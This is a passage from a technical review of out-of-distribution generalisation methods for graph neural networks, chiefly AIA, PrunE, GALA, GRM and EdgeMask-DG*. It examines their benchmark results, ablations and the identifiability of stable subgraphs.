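They also estimated how much of one set of graphs falls outside the range of another, again from 0 to 1. In the split with larger test graphs, this figure was 0.52 between the training and test graphs. AIA reduced it to 0.10 and random deletion to 0.16. But random deletion lowered accuracy from 51.7 to 45.6 per cent, while AIA raised it to 55.9. Altered graphs that look more like the test graphs evidently don't help much if the motif is damaged.

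In an ablation, removing either the stable mask or the adversary made AIA perform worse. A version that kept the stable mask but replaced the adversary's mask with a random one still beat plain training, though not the full method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from protecting the stable part while the rest of the graph varies, with the adversary adding to it.

In December 2025, Zeng and Gan (2025), in *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, extended AIA with a contrastive loss. For each graph, this loss pulls the representation of the stable part towards that of the altered graph and pushes it away from those of the unstable parts:

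$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_s,\,h_a)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h_s,\,h_a)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h_s,\,h_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $h_s$, $h_a$ and $h_j$ represent the stable part, the altered graph and an unstable part, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose there is one unstable part, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the stable part has a similarity of 0.9 to the altered graph. The loss is 0.18 if its similarity to the unstable part is 0.1, and 0.69 if that similarity is also 0.9. The extension adds a similar loss to the adversary, which pushes the unstable part away from the original graph.

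These losses separate whichever two parts the masks already select. If the stable mask selects the ladder, the contrastive loss may reinforce the mistake. Zeng and Gan acknowledge that the approach lacks a solid theoretical foundation and leave open whether it finds stable features more consistently than AIA.

The extension's results are mixed. On the GOOD-Motif split with larger test graphs, it reached 63.7 per cent accuracy, against 55.9 for AIA. In the test on paths, it scored 69.8 per cent against 68.9 for AIA, but Sui and colleagues had reported 73.6 for AIA in that test. Across six molecular datasets with two splits each, it beat AIA in ten of twelve comparisons. Without its contrastive loss, the extension did worse than AIA on the Molbbbp molecular dataset.

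### Accuracy and recovered edges

The table lists the accuracies, in per cent, that Yao and colleagues reported. The last three columns are for a version of Spurious-Motif in which every graph has two stable shapes.

| Method | Path bases | Larger graphs | $b = 0.4$ | $b = 0.6$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.7 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| DIR | 62.1 | 52.3 | – | – | – |
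| GSAT | 60.4 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| CIGA | 68.7 | 49.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
| AIA | 72.9 | 55.9 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 58.1 |
| PrunE | 91.5 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 66.8 |

PrunE's lead of nearly 19 points on path bases is too large to be due to chance, since its scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 across four runs. DIR and GSAT did worse than plain training on path bases, so selecting a subgraph can be worse than using the whole graph. Most of the baseline figures in the first two columns come from earlier papers, which used the same type of network.

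In the last three columns, PrunE beats the best rival by at most 2.6 points, with standard deviations of 3 to 8 points. At $b = 0.4$, AIA scored higher than PrunE. Plain training did no worse at $b = 0.9$ than at $b = 0.4$. If the link between base and label caused most of plain training's errors, its accuracy should have fallen as the link grew stronger. Something else must make this version hard, perhaps the second shape.

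A version of GOOD-Motif tests the bias itself more clearly. It uses the same bases throughout but changes how strongly they correlate with each motif. On this version, plain training scored 81.4 per cent, AIA 82.5 and PrunE 90.3.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether PrunE finds the right edges. In the split with path bases, 90 per cent of the edges in the lower-rated half were spurious, and this half contained 74 per cent of all spurious edges. These figures imply that about 61 per cent of all edges were spurious, so in a random half, about 61 per cent of the edges would be spurious, and the half would contain 50 per cent of all spurious edges. They also imply that about 13 per cent of the motif edges fell in the lower half, compared with 50 per cent under a random ranking.

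In the split with larger graphs, 98 per cent of the edges in the lower half were spurious, but this is not an improvement, because about 94 per cent of all edges were spurious. About 13 per cent of the motif edges were again in the lower half. Nearly all of these were in the lowest tenth, so the mask rated them among the least useful edges in the graph. One explanation is that the mask works on most graphs and fails completely on the rest.

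Large bases are also hard for PrunE because it tries to keep at least half of the edges, most of which must be spurious when the base is large. LIRS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, scored 74.5 per cent on the larger graphs, compared with 66.5 per cent for PrunE. LIRS learns spurious features first and then separates them from the rest, which may be easier when the spurious part is larger. It scored only 75.5 per cent on path bases.

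### Why the data may not show which part is stable

None of these methods uses annotations of the stable part of the graph. They infer it from how subgraphs relate to labels, so the ambiguity that Chen, Bian and colleagues proved for pooled training domains also applies here. In that setting, a stable subgraph and a spurious one can match the label equally often.

Their two assumptions are variation sufficiency and variation consistency. Variation sufficiency means that every spurious pattern's relation to the label varies between training domains, while the stable pattern's relation doesn't. Variation consistency means that the spurious and stable patterns aren't equally strong predictors of the label. Without variation sufficiency, even domain labels don't help. If every molecule in both domains pairs a functional group with the same scaffold, nothing in the data distinguishes their effects.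 They consider variation consistency realistic for molecules because the way chemists collect data is unlikely to change whether a functional group or a scaffold is the stronger predictor.

These assumptions rule out an exact tie but leave some cases ambiguous. Suppose each graph contains a ring and a star, and there are two training domains of equal size. In one world, the ring is stable and matches the label 70 per cent of the time in both domains, while the star matches it 95 per cent of the time in one and 85 in the other. In a second world, the star is stable at 90 per cent in both domains, while the ring matches 60 per cent of the time in one and 80 in the other. Both worlds meet both assumptions. But if each piece matches the label independently of the other, the two worlds give the same pooled data, with the ring at 70 per cent and the star at 90. Domain labels would make it possible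 to identify the stable piece, because only that piece has the same rate in both domains.

GALA, a method from Chen, Bian and colleagues, needs a further condition to get around this. It first trains an assistant, an ordinary classifier that should pick up spurious patterns. It then separates the training graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and selects the subgraph that graphs with the same label share across the two groups.

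When the ring is the stable part, the assistant model bases its predictions on the star, because the star predicts the label better. The star therefore matches the label in every graph the assistant gets right and in none that it gets wrong. The ring matches the label 70 per cent of the time in both groups, so GALA correctly selects the ring. When the star is the stable part, the assistant still uses the star and the groups are the same, so GALA wrongly selects the ring again.

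Chen, Bian and colleagues argue that when the stable part is stronger, the assistant learns both parts and the stable one is still the best choice. But when there are only two pieces, the most accurate assistant follows the 90 per cent piece whenever they disagree. Their theorem avoids this problem by requiring that, among graphs with the same label, the spurious parts in one group are independent of those in the other. It also assumes that the size of the stable part is known. Pooled training data can't be used to confirm that the assistant has divided the graphs as the theorem requires.

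The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of several methods tested on artificial graphs with three classes. The column headings show how strongly the stable piece and the spurious piece are each linked to the label.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Subgraph selector, plain training | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
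| GREA (a refinement of DIR) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| GSAT | 80.5 | 78.1 | 48.6 | 36.6 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

Every method except GALA lost at least 24 points when the spurious piece went from slightly weaker than the stable one to slightly stronger. A subgraph selector with no special objective did about as well as GREA and better than GSAT in most columns, so their extra objectives added little here.

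GALA did well in all four settings, including those where the stable piece was stronger. No two settings swap the same pair of values, such as 0.8 and 0.9 in one and 0.9 and 0.8 in the other, so they don't test the ambiguity directly. Differences in the shape of the two pieces may also have helped GALA. On GOOD-Motif with path bases, Zeng and Gan measured 55.0 per cent for GALA, below the 68.7 they list for plain training.

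The same objection applies to PrunE and AIA, since both favour whatever predicts the label well in the pooled training graphs. PrunE is partly protected because it may keep both the stable and the spurious part, but the classifier can then still rely on the spurious one.

### From whole graphs to single nodes

In the citation and Twitch tasks, the labels belong to nodes. Chen, Bian and colleagues write that their results extend to this case if each node's surroundings count as a separate graph. The ambiguity carries over, because two patterns in a paper's neighbourhood can match its research area equally well. The methods are harder to transfer. Yao and colleagues state that PrunE can't be applied directly to node tasks, because these involve different kinds of shift, the nodes depend on one another, and extracting a subgraph for each node takes too much computation.

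With $\eta = 0.75$, PrunE's size constraint would remove about 3,900 of the 15,602 links in the ACM collection. The constraint doesn't require these removals to be spread evenly, so one paper could lose all three of its links while another lost none. This is a problem because each paper in a citation graph needs its own prediction, whereas for a molecule only the combined effect on a single prediction matters. A limit for each node would be safer.

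An edge can also be stable for one prediction and spurious for another. A link between a databases paper and a networking paper might be good evidence about the databases paper but misleading about the networking one. Giving each direction of the edge its own mask value would help in a one-layer network. With two layers, each message also reaches the neighbours of the paper that receives it, so a single mask value affects several predictions. Selecting a separate subgraph for every paper would avoid this, but the ACM collection would need 9,360 overlapping subgraphs.

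## Benchmark results on unseen graphs

Bhattacharya and Manwani tested EdgeMask-DG* on seven tasks in which a network must label the nodes of graphs it didn't train on. Between their abstract and their list of contributions, they claim new best results on all seven. Their tables support this for Cora, Amazon-Photo, Twitch, and the three citation collections taken together. On Facebook-100, Elliptic and ArXiv, several older methods did better.

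### The tests

The citation test holds out each of the three collections in turn. The other six tasks come from Wu and colleagues, who set aside separate domains for training, validation and testing.

| Test | What the network predicts | Training | Validation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 artificial classes of paper | 1 graph | 1 graph | 8 graphs |
| Amazon-Photo | 10 artificial classes of product | 1 graph | 1 graph | 8 graphs |
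| Twitch | Use of explicit language | Germany | England | 5 other regions |
| Facebook-100 | One of two classes of user | 3 universities | Cornell, Yale | Penn, Brown, Texas |
| Elliptic | Illicit Bitcoin transactions | 5 snapshots | 5 snapshots | 33 snapshots |
| ArXiv | 40 subject areas of papers | Before 2011 | 2011–2014 | 2014–2020 |

In Amazon-Photo, an edge joins two products that customers often buy together. In Elliptic, each node is a transaction and each edge is a flow of payment. Facebook-100 contains friendship networks from American universities in 2005.

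Four of these six tests measure accuracy. Twitch uses ROC-AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random user who uses explicit language than to a random user who doesn't, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Elliptic uses the F1 score because illicit transactions are rare. If 10 per cent of transactions were illicit, a network that labelled every transaction licit would be 90 per cent accurate but have an F1 score of 0.

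### The scores

The table compares EdgeMask-DG* with plain training, GRM, and the best of the other methods. All figures are percentages from Bhattacharya and Manwani's tables. GraphAug is their name for Chen and colleagues' method, which deletes low-weight edges and adds cluster edges. EERM is Wu and colleagues' edge-editing method.

| Test | Plain training | EdgeMask-DG* | GRM | Best other method |
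|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation collections, average F1 | 65.2 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 71.2, GraphAug |
| Cora, worst domain | 65.0 | 78.0 | 74.2 | 71.3, IS-GIB |
| Cora, average | 68.2 | 83.2 | 81.2 | 78.6, IS-GIB |
| Amazon-Photo, worst domain | 84.4 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 90.8, EERM |
| Amazon-Photo, average | 88.6 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 91.8, EERM |
| Twitch, worst domain | 49.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 51.6, EERM |
| Twitch, average | 52.2 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 56.0, IS-GIB |
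| Facebook-100, worst domain | 50.5 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 51.4, MMD |
| Facebook-100, average | 52.8 | 52.1 | 55.1 | 54.6, IS-GIB |
| Elliptic, average | 61.6 | 69.7 | 88.0 | 71.8, DRNN |
| ArXiv, average | 44.8 | 45.9 | 53.6 | 49.4, MARIO |

EdgeMask-DG* beat plain training on every test except Facebook-100, usually by a wide margin. Its lead over the best rival is less certain. On the citation collections, it averaged 73.81 per cent and GRM averaged 73.28. These averages combine micro-F1, which equals accuracy here, with macro-F1, which gives each research area equal weight. On micro-F1 alone, the lead is only 0.07 points. When Citationv1 was the unseen collection, the two methods scored 79.14 and 79.13 per cent, a difference of about one paper in 8,935. GRM was more accurate on DBLPv7 and EdgeMask-DG* on ACMv9, each by 1 to 1.5 points. Nearly all of the overall lead comes from macro-F1, where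 EdgeMask-DG* was 1 point ahead, probably because it did better on the smaller research areas.

Repeated runs of EdgeMask-DG* can differ by more than its 0.53-point lead over GRM. Bhattacharya and Manwani varied the number of nearest neighbours in one set of runs and the number of clusters in another. Both sets include the default of 10 neighbours and 100 clusters, but average micro-F1 at this setting was 73.1 per cent in one set and 74.6 per cent in the other. This gap is about three times the lead over GRM, though it may be due to chance because these were single runs.

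On Twitch, EdgeMask-DG* and GRM tied in the worst domain, but EdgeMask-DG* led by 2.6 points on average. This is the best evidence in the table that it can outperform other methods when the edges change. It was trained only on the German network, so it can't have identified unreliable edges by comparing several source graphs.

Among the ten methods in the tables for the other three tests, EdgeMask-DG* came fifth on ArXiv, seventh on Elliptic and ninth on Facebook-100.

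### Two tests in which the edges stay the same

The only numerical result in the abstract of Bhattacharya and Manwani's paper is a rise in worst-domain accuracy on Cora from 74.2 to 78.0 per cent. But the Cora domains differ in their node features, not their edges.

Wu and colleagues made these domains from a single citation graph. They fed its original features and edges to a graph neural network with random weights and used the output as the papers' labels. They then fed those labels and a number identifying the domain to a second random network and used its output as extra features. Repeating the second step with ten domain numbers gave ten graphs. No step adds or removes an edge. They made the Amazon-Photo domains the same way.

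In a simplified version, the extra feature is twice the label number plus the domain number. In domain 0, papers with labels 1 and 2 have the values 2 and 4, so a classifier can separate them perfectly by checking whether the value is above 3. In domain 3, the values are 5 and 7, so the same rule gives every paper label 2. The original features still predict the labels as well as before.

In Cora and Amazon-Photo, the features change and the edges stay the same, which is the reverse of the fixed-features assumption. The results on them are evidence that EdgeMask-DG* relies less than its rivals on misleading features, but they don't show that it copes with structural shift. EdgeMask-DG* has the best average on two of the five tests in which the edges change, the citation collections and Twitch.

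It isn't obvious why weakening edges should protect a network from misleading features, but the added edges may be part of the reason. In the simplified example, papers with the same label have the same extra feature within each domain, though its value differs between domains. A method that links papers with similar features would therefore link papers with the same label, on the test graphs as well as the training graph. In the real data the match would be looser, because the second random network also mixes information between neighbours. EdgeMask-DG* builds edges from feature similarity, and if it also does so on test graphs, it could benefit from the way the benchmark was made. But this can't explain its whole lead, because the added edges contribute only 1.1 points to the Cora average in the paper's ablation.

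The two datasets also differ in how much the edges matter. According to Wu and colleagues, a neighbour's features help to classify a paper in Cora but add very little to a product's own features in Amazon-Photo. They suggest that this makes Cora harder, because stable and spurious features are more difficult to tell apart once a network that relies on neighbouring nodes has mixed them together.

The precision of the Cora figure is also in some doubt. Bhattacharya and Manwani state in the caption to their table that the worst-domain values for EdgeMask-DG* come from a single run and have no margin of error, but the table gives a margin of 1.2 points. If the caption is right, the 3.8-point gain is the difference between one run and an average over several.

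### GRM and whether its results can be checked

*Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Wang, Tan et al., 2025) introduces GRM, which generates a new version of the graph around each node, with the same nodes but new features and edge weights. Methods that select a stable subgraph have to either keep or drop each node and edge, but an atom in a molecule, for example, may carry both stable and spurious information.

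An encoder, which is itself a graph neural network, gives each node $i$ a random vector $\mathbf{z}_i$ drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the node's surroundings. A linear function of $\mathbf{z}_i$ gives the node's new features. The weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\big(f_e(\mathbf{z}_i) \cdot f_e(\mathbf{z}_j)\big)$$

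where $f_e$ is another linear function. If $f_e$ gives (1, 0) for one node and (2, 1) for the other, their product is 2 and the edge has a weight of 0.88. This applies to every pair of nodes, so GRM can strengthen connections that the original graph lacks, which a mask can't do.

A classifier then predicts the label from the generated graph. Both parts minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \alpha \mathcal{L}_r + \beta \mathcal{L}_d$$

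where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the ordinary classification loss. The term $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution and the edge weights close to a chosen value $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.5$, an edge weight of 0.5 costs nothing and one of 0.9 costs 0.37. The term $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the average distance between each $\mathbf{z}_i$ and a vector that the encoder computes from the nodes in the training graph with the most influence on node $i$'s neighbours. Wang and colleagues intend $\mathcal{L}_d$ to make the vectors less dependent on the domain. It's hard to see why it would, since it pulls them towards something computed from the domain. But removing it lowered accuracy more than removing either of the other components did, especially on Twitch and Facebook-100.

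GRM had the highest average on Facebook-100, Elliptic and ArXiv. Its lead was largest on Elliptic, where it scored 88.0 per cent against 71.8 for the next best method. On Wang and colleagues' other five tests with node labels, it led the older methods by 0.5 to 4.2 points, and on four tests with whole-graph labels by at most about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the Elliptic result to the large number of test domains, which they count as nine, but GRM led by only 2.6 points on Cora and 0.9 on Amazon-Photo, which have eight each.

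An outlier this large should be checked independently. Bhattacharya and Manwani go further and call GRM's results on Elliptic and ArXiv unverifiable, saying that its code isn't public. They then compare EdgeMask-DG* with the remaining methods. However, Wang and colleagues' abstract links to a public code repository. The link may not have worked when Bhattacharya and Manwani needed it, but they don't mention it.

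Their own tables are also hard to reconcile with this remark. They list GRM scores for the three citation collections, which are not among the six node-labelling datasets that Wang and colleagues used. Another table gives the effect of adding edges to GRM's training graphs on six datasets, including Elliptic and ArXiv, averaged over five runs. Someone must have run GRM, or a reimplementation of it, to get these numbers. The headline gain of 3.8 points on Cora is also measured against GRM, whose score there carries no warning. If GRM's results are too uncertain to count where it wins, this gain is uncertain too.

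### Facebook-100

Bhattacharya and Manwani blame uninformative features for the weak results on Facebook-100. Edges built from feature similarity would then be unreliable.

Low scores for every method fit this explanation. The best average was 55.1 per cent on a task with two classes, where random guessing gives 50. But EdgeMask-DG* scored 45.4 per cent on one test graph, which is clearly worse than random guesses based on useless features would have done. Two other explanations seem more likely for that score. The model may have learned a pattern that is reversed at that university, which could happen if friends share a label less often there than in the training graphs. Or it may have given most users the label that is less common there. The number of users it assigned to each class would help decide between these explanations.

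The loss also seems to come from a single university. If the worst-domain and average figures come from the same runs, EdgeMask-DG* averaged about 55.5 per cent on the other two test graphs, compared with 54.0 for plain training. The university with the bad result may be Penn. It has 41,554 users, while most of the training networks have a few thousand, and plain training scored lowest there in Wu and colleagues' tests.

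The added edges don't appear to be the cause either. In the ablation, the masked method scored 51.2 per cent with the original friendships alone and 52.1 per cent with the added edges.

Results on Facebook-100 also depend on which universities supply the training data. Wu and colleagues found that plain training scored 54.5 per cent on Brown when the training graphs came from Johns Hopkins, Caltech and Amherst, but 50.4 per cent when they came from Binghamton, Duke and Princeton. The plain-training average in Bhattacharya and Manwani's table matches Wu and colleagues' average for the first set. Bhattacharya and Manwani don't specify which universities they used to train EdgeMask-DG*, and a different choice could easily change its score by more than the 0.7 points by which it trails plain training.

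### Graphs that change over time

On Elliptic and ArXiv, the test data come later than the training data. The methods that beat EdgeMask-DG* there aren't specialised for change over time, although Bhattacharya and Manwani suggest that methods with this specialisation may have an advantage. DRNN, which scored 71.8 per cent on Elliptic, is a general method that trains a network to do well on the group of examples where it does worst. MARIO, which scored 49.4 per cent on ArXiv, uses contrastive learning and is designed to discard information that isn't needed for the prediction.

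The fixed-features assumption is more likely to be the problem. Wu and colleagues show that the share of illicit transactions in Elliptic differs clearly between the training, validation and test snapshots, and they expect the popularity of research topics in ArXiv to change over the years. The assumption rules out both kinds of change. Because every method faces these changes, they explain why EdgeMask-DG* loses its advantage better than they explain why some rivals do well.

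Bhattacharya and Manwani's figures for the three ArXiv test periods are more encouraging than the average. EdgeMask-DG* beat plain training by 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two earlier periods, and by 2.8 points in the latest, which is furthest in time from the training data.

For Elliptic, Bhattacharya and Manwani's table also gives three test periods. Wu and colleagues divided the test snapshots into nine, and Bhattacharya and Manwani don't explain how their three periods relate to those. Wu and colleagues' scores fell sharply after the seventh period, when the closure of an online black market changed the pattern of transactions. If the three periods cover only the early snapshots, the scores leave out the hardest part of the test.

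### Different networks under the same training method

A score depends on the graph neural network as well as on the method used to train it. Bhattacharya and Manwani report that GraphAug scored 67.25 per cent on the citation collections with a GCN and 71.23 per cent with a GIN. This difference of about 4 points is more than seven times the lead of EdgeMask-DG* over GRM.

Wu and colleagues found similar results on the ArXiv dataset. They tested GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own features separately from its neighbours', and GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. With plain training, GPRGNN was about 5 points more accurate than GraphSAGE in all three test periods. Switching from plain training to EERM changed accuracy by between −0.5 and 3.5 points. On this dataset, switching from GraphSAGE to GPRGNN therefore improved accuracy more than switching to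 EERM did.

EdgeMask-DG* and its rivals used different networks. For the six tests other than the citation collections, Bhattacharya and Manwani's figures for the rival methods are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, including the margins of error. Wang and colleagues used a two-layer GCN for all of these rivals, whereas EdgeMask-DG* uses a graph attention network. Bhattacharya and Manwani name the attention network among their baselines, but their main tables have no row for it with plain training. The gains over plain training, such as the 15 points on Cora and 7 on Twitch, therefore combine the effects of the mask, the added edges and the different network.

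It is hard to guess how much the network contributes. The plain attention network had no advantage in Chen and colleagues' citation test, which suggests that attention alone isn't responsible for the result there. Attention could still matter on other datasets or with a particular training method. The effect of using GIN, for example, depended on the training method. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a plain GIN had an average micro-F1 of 61 per cent on the unseen collections, well below the 67 per cent for plain training in Bhattacharya and Manwani's table, but with GraphAug, GIN beat the GCN. Adding a fixed number of points for a better network therefore wouldn't correct the comparison.

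### Choosing a model without the target

Every method has settings, such as the number of training steps or the strength of a penalty. In domain generalisation, researchers must choose these without labels from the target domain, because picking the settings that do best on the test graphs would let the test labels influence the trained model.

Wu and colleagues avoid this with separate validation domains. They tune settings on those domains, train for a fixed number of epochs, and report the test score from the epoch with the best validation score. The method works well only if the validation domain resembles the unseen ones. On Twitch, the validation network is England, where users have about 10 connections each, while in the five test networks they have between 17 and 46. Settings that suit England's sparser network may not be the best for the test networks.

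Choosing a validation set is harder with the citation collections, because two are used for training and the other for testing, which leaves none. Holding back some papers from the training collections would help detect overfitting, but wouldn't show how well a network performs on a new collection. Holding back an entire collection would leave just one to train on. Bhattacharya and Manwani don't describe a validation set for these tests.

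The results depend a good deal on the choice of settings. Raising the number of nearest neighbours from 3 to 50 lowered average micro-F1 on the unseen collections from 73.8 to 63.6 per cent. Because this comparison used the test data, it shows which value is best for the test but not how anyone could have known it in advance. The main experiments kept the default of 10 neighbours although 3 did better, and 100 clusters although 200 did better, which suggests that these two settings weren't simply chosen for the best test score. The sampling of added edges was also adjusted for different datasets, without an explanation of how the values were chosen.

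### Results when other researchers run the tests

Researchers usually know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it, so results for older methods in later papers are a useful check. Wang and colleagues compared seven earlier methods with plain training on six datasets, using the same GCN throughout.

DRNN, MMD and ARM, which come from general machine learning, averaged lower scores than plain training in 11 of 18 comparisons. On Twitch, all three scored below 50 per cent, so they ranked users worse than random guessing. DRNN and MMD need several training domains, which some of the datasets lack, so Wang and colleagues gave them artificial ones produced by EERM. This may partly explain the low scores.

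The four methods designed for graphs (EERM, LiSA, IS-GIB and MARIO) did much better. They beat plain training in 23 of 24 comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the other. This is reasonable evidence that such methods can help, though the size of the gain varies. Wu and colleagues reported that EERM improved F1 scores on Elliptic by about 10 per cent on average. In the later test, EERM scored 61.9 per cent and plain training scored 61.6, with EERM ahead by 6.7 points in one period and behind by 6.2 in another. The two studies used different networks and grouped the test snapshots differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

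EERM also did far worse than plain training when Liu and colleagues trained a network on ACM papers and tested it on DBLP papers. They used one training collection instead of two, but the shift was the same kind as in the citation tests here, where EERM beat plain training by 3 points on average. A method's rank can evidently change a great deal when someone else sets up a similar test.

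## How much of the gain comes from the mask

The benchmark scores of EdgeMask-DG* reflect the combined effects of its mask, its added edges and its attention network. An ablation study is meant to separate such effects by removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how performance changes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic designs, one that removes a component from the complete method and one that starts from a baseline and adds components in turn. If two components partly do the same job, the two designs give different estimates of how much each contributes.

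*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argues that papers too often combine many changes without ablations, even though the gain may come from careful tuning. Bhattacharya and Manwani did run ablations, but their results support a smaller role for the mask than they claim.

### Four versions of the method

They tested the original and enriched graphs, each with and without the mask. The table gives the averages over five runs, in per cent. The first three rows show micro-F1 on the unseen citation collection, and the others use the same measures as the benchmark tests.

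| Test | Original graph | Original graph, mask | Enriched graph | Enriched graph, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLPv7 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Citationv1 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| ACMv9 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Cora | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Amazon-Photo | 92.5 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Twitch | 55.2 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| Facebook-100 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| Elliptic | 67.2 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
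| ArXiv | 44.3 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 45.9 |

The mask adds 0.8 to 1.8 points on the original graph but only 0.3 to 1.1 on the enriched one. The added edges alone bring 1.3 to 3.7 points, more than the mask alone in every row.

Averaged over the nine rows, the complete method gains 2.9 points over the version with neither component. Adding the edges first gains 2.3 points, and then adding the mask gains another 0.6. Adding the mask first gains 1.3 points, and then adding the edges gains another 1.6. The mask therefore accounts for between 21 and 44 per cent of the gain, depending on the order.

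In every row, the mask and the edges together add less than the sum of their separate gains, although Bhattacharya and Manwani call the combination synergistic, which would normally mean that they add more. On Twitch, for example, the mask alone adds 1.8 points and the edges alone add 3.4, but together they add 4.1 instead of 5.2.

A ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain this. Accuracy is harder to improve near 100 per cent, so it may be fairer to compare the share of errors that each component removes. On Amazon-Photo, the mask removes 16 per cent of the errors and the added edges remove 24 per cent. Independent effects of that size would leave an error rate of 4.8 per cent, but the actual rate is 5.2. In the other eight rows, the two components together also remove fewer errors than independent effects would. The difference in most rows is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the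 components may be independent, but the table gives no evidence that they strengthen each other.

The paper also reports that the complete method beats the next best version by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The next best version is always the enriched graph without a mask, but the complete method beats it by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The 2.3 seems to come from comparing the complete method on Twitch with a version that has the mask but no added edges.

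The mask probably helps a little, but gains this small could be partly due to chance. Going by the reported standard deviations, the mask's gain on the enriched graph is more than twice its standard error in only two rows, Citationv1 and ACMv9. Its gain on the original graph exceeds twice the standard error in seven rows, and the gain from the added edges does so in all nine. If the versions shared random seeds, the differences may be more reliable than this suggests. The mask also helped in every row, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if it made no difference and the rows were independent.

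The ablation gives only averages over test domains, so it doesn't show how much the mask contributed to the paper's headline result, the method's accuracy in the worst Cora domain, even though the method is designed for worst cases.

### What the version without a mask was

According to the ablation's caption, "no mask" is the same as EERM, the edge-editing method of Wu and colleagues, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The table below compares EERM's average in the benchmark tests with the score of the version without a mask. The last two columns show the change in points from adding edges, first in the ablation and then in a separate test where Bhattacharya and Manwani added edges to several methods' training graphs.

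| Test | EERM, benchmark | No mask, ablation | Effect of added edges, ablation | Effect of added edges on EERM, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.5 | 81.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Amazon-Photo | 91.8 | 92.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Twitch | 54.1 | 55.2 | +3.4 | −1.1 |
| Facebook-100 | 54.3 | 50.1 | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Elliptic | 61.9 | 67.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| ArXiv | 47.8 | 44.3 | +1.3 | −0.8 |

The method has two reported scores on Cora, 70.5 and 81.0 per cent. If the method and graphs were the same both times, something else must have changed. The same added edges also help the method on all six tests in one experiment and hurt it on all six in another, which shouldn't happen unless the experiments differ in some other way.

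"EERM" may be a typo for "ERM" (plain training), but that wouldn't resolve the conflict. Plain training scored 68.2 per cent on Cora in the benchmark tests, and added edges lowered its score by 0.8 points in the separate test. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that "no mask" means the attention network of EdgeMask-DG* trained without a mask, while the other methods used a GCN. An attention network can give less weight to poor neighbours, so it might benefit from edges that harm a GCN.

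Much of the benchmark gain may come from the choice of network or some other part of the set-up. EdgeMask-DG* beat plain training by 15.0 points on Cora, but a version without the mask or the added edges already gained 12.8 of those points. That version also gained 5.6 of the 8.1 points on Elliptic, 3.9 of 6.2 on Amazon-Photo and 3.0 of 7.1 on Twitch. On Facebook-100 and ArXiv, it did worse than plain training.

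This explanation would also weaken one of the paper's main arguments for the mask. Bhattacharya and Manwani call masking essential because, without it, the added edges introduce more noise than signal. Their evidence is that these edges lowered the average scores of four other methods on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. But in the ablation, the added edges raised the score of a network without a mask in all nine rows. The effect of added edges seems to depend on the network or the kind of edge. When Chen and colleagues added cluster edges to the complete citation graphs, a GIN's micro-F1 on ACMv9 rose by only 0.4 points. In the ablation, nearest-neighbour and cluster edges together added 3.7 points on the same collection.

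If the caption is right and the baseline is EERM, the ablation would replace one adversary with another instead of removing it, because EERM has an adversary of its own. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how models transfer knowledge between data tables, requires a control that tests whether a component is useful for prediction to remove that component but keep the remaining information, the form of the input, the model and the training procedure the same. Most of the controls in its audit of 25 published comparisons did not isolate the usefulness claimed for the component. EERM would fail as a control for the mask because it changes the training procedure.

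### A penalty too small to matter

Bhattacharya and Manwani tested six values of $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on the mean mask value, using ACMv9 as the unseen collection. They again did five runs for each value.

| $\lambda$ | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.60 | 71.54 |
| 0.00001 | 71.78 | 72.69 |
| 0.0001 | 70.85 | 71.48 |
| 0.001 | 71.59 | 72.18 |
| 0.01 | 71.63 | 72.65 |
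| 0.1 | 71.49 | 72.18 |

The paper concludes that a nonzero penalty consistently improves performance and is a key component of the method. But macro-F1 was slightly lower at $\lambda = 0.0001$ than at $\lambda = 0$, so one of the ten comparisons contradicts "consistently". The effect sizes are a bigger problem. Mask values can't exceed 1, so at $\lambda = 0.00001$ the penalty is at most 0.00001, yet it apparently raised micro-F1 by 1.18 points. Most of that gain disappeared at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and returned at $\lambda = 0.001$.

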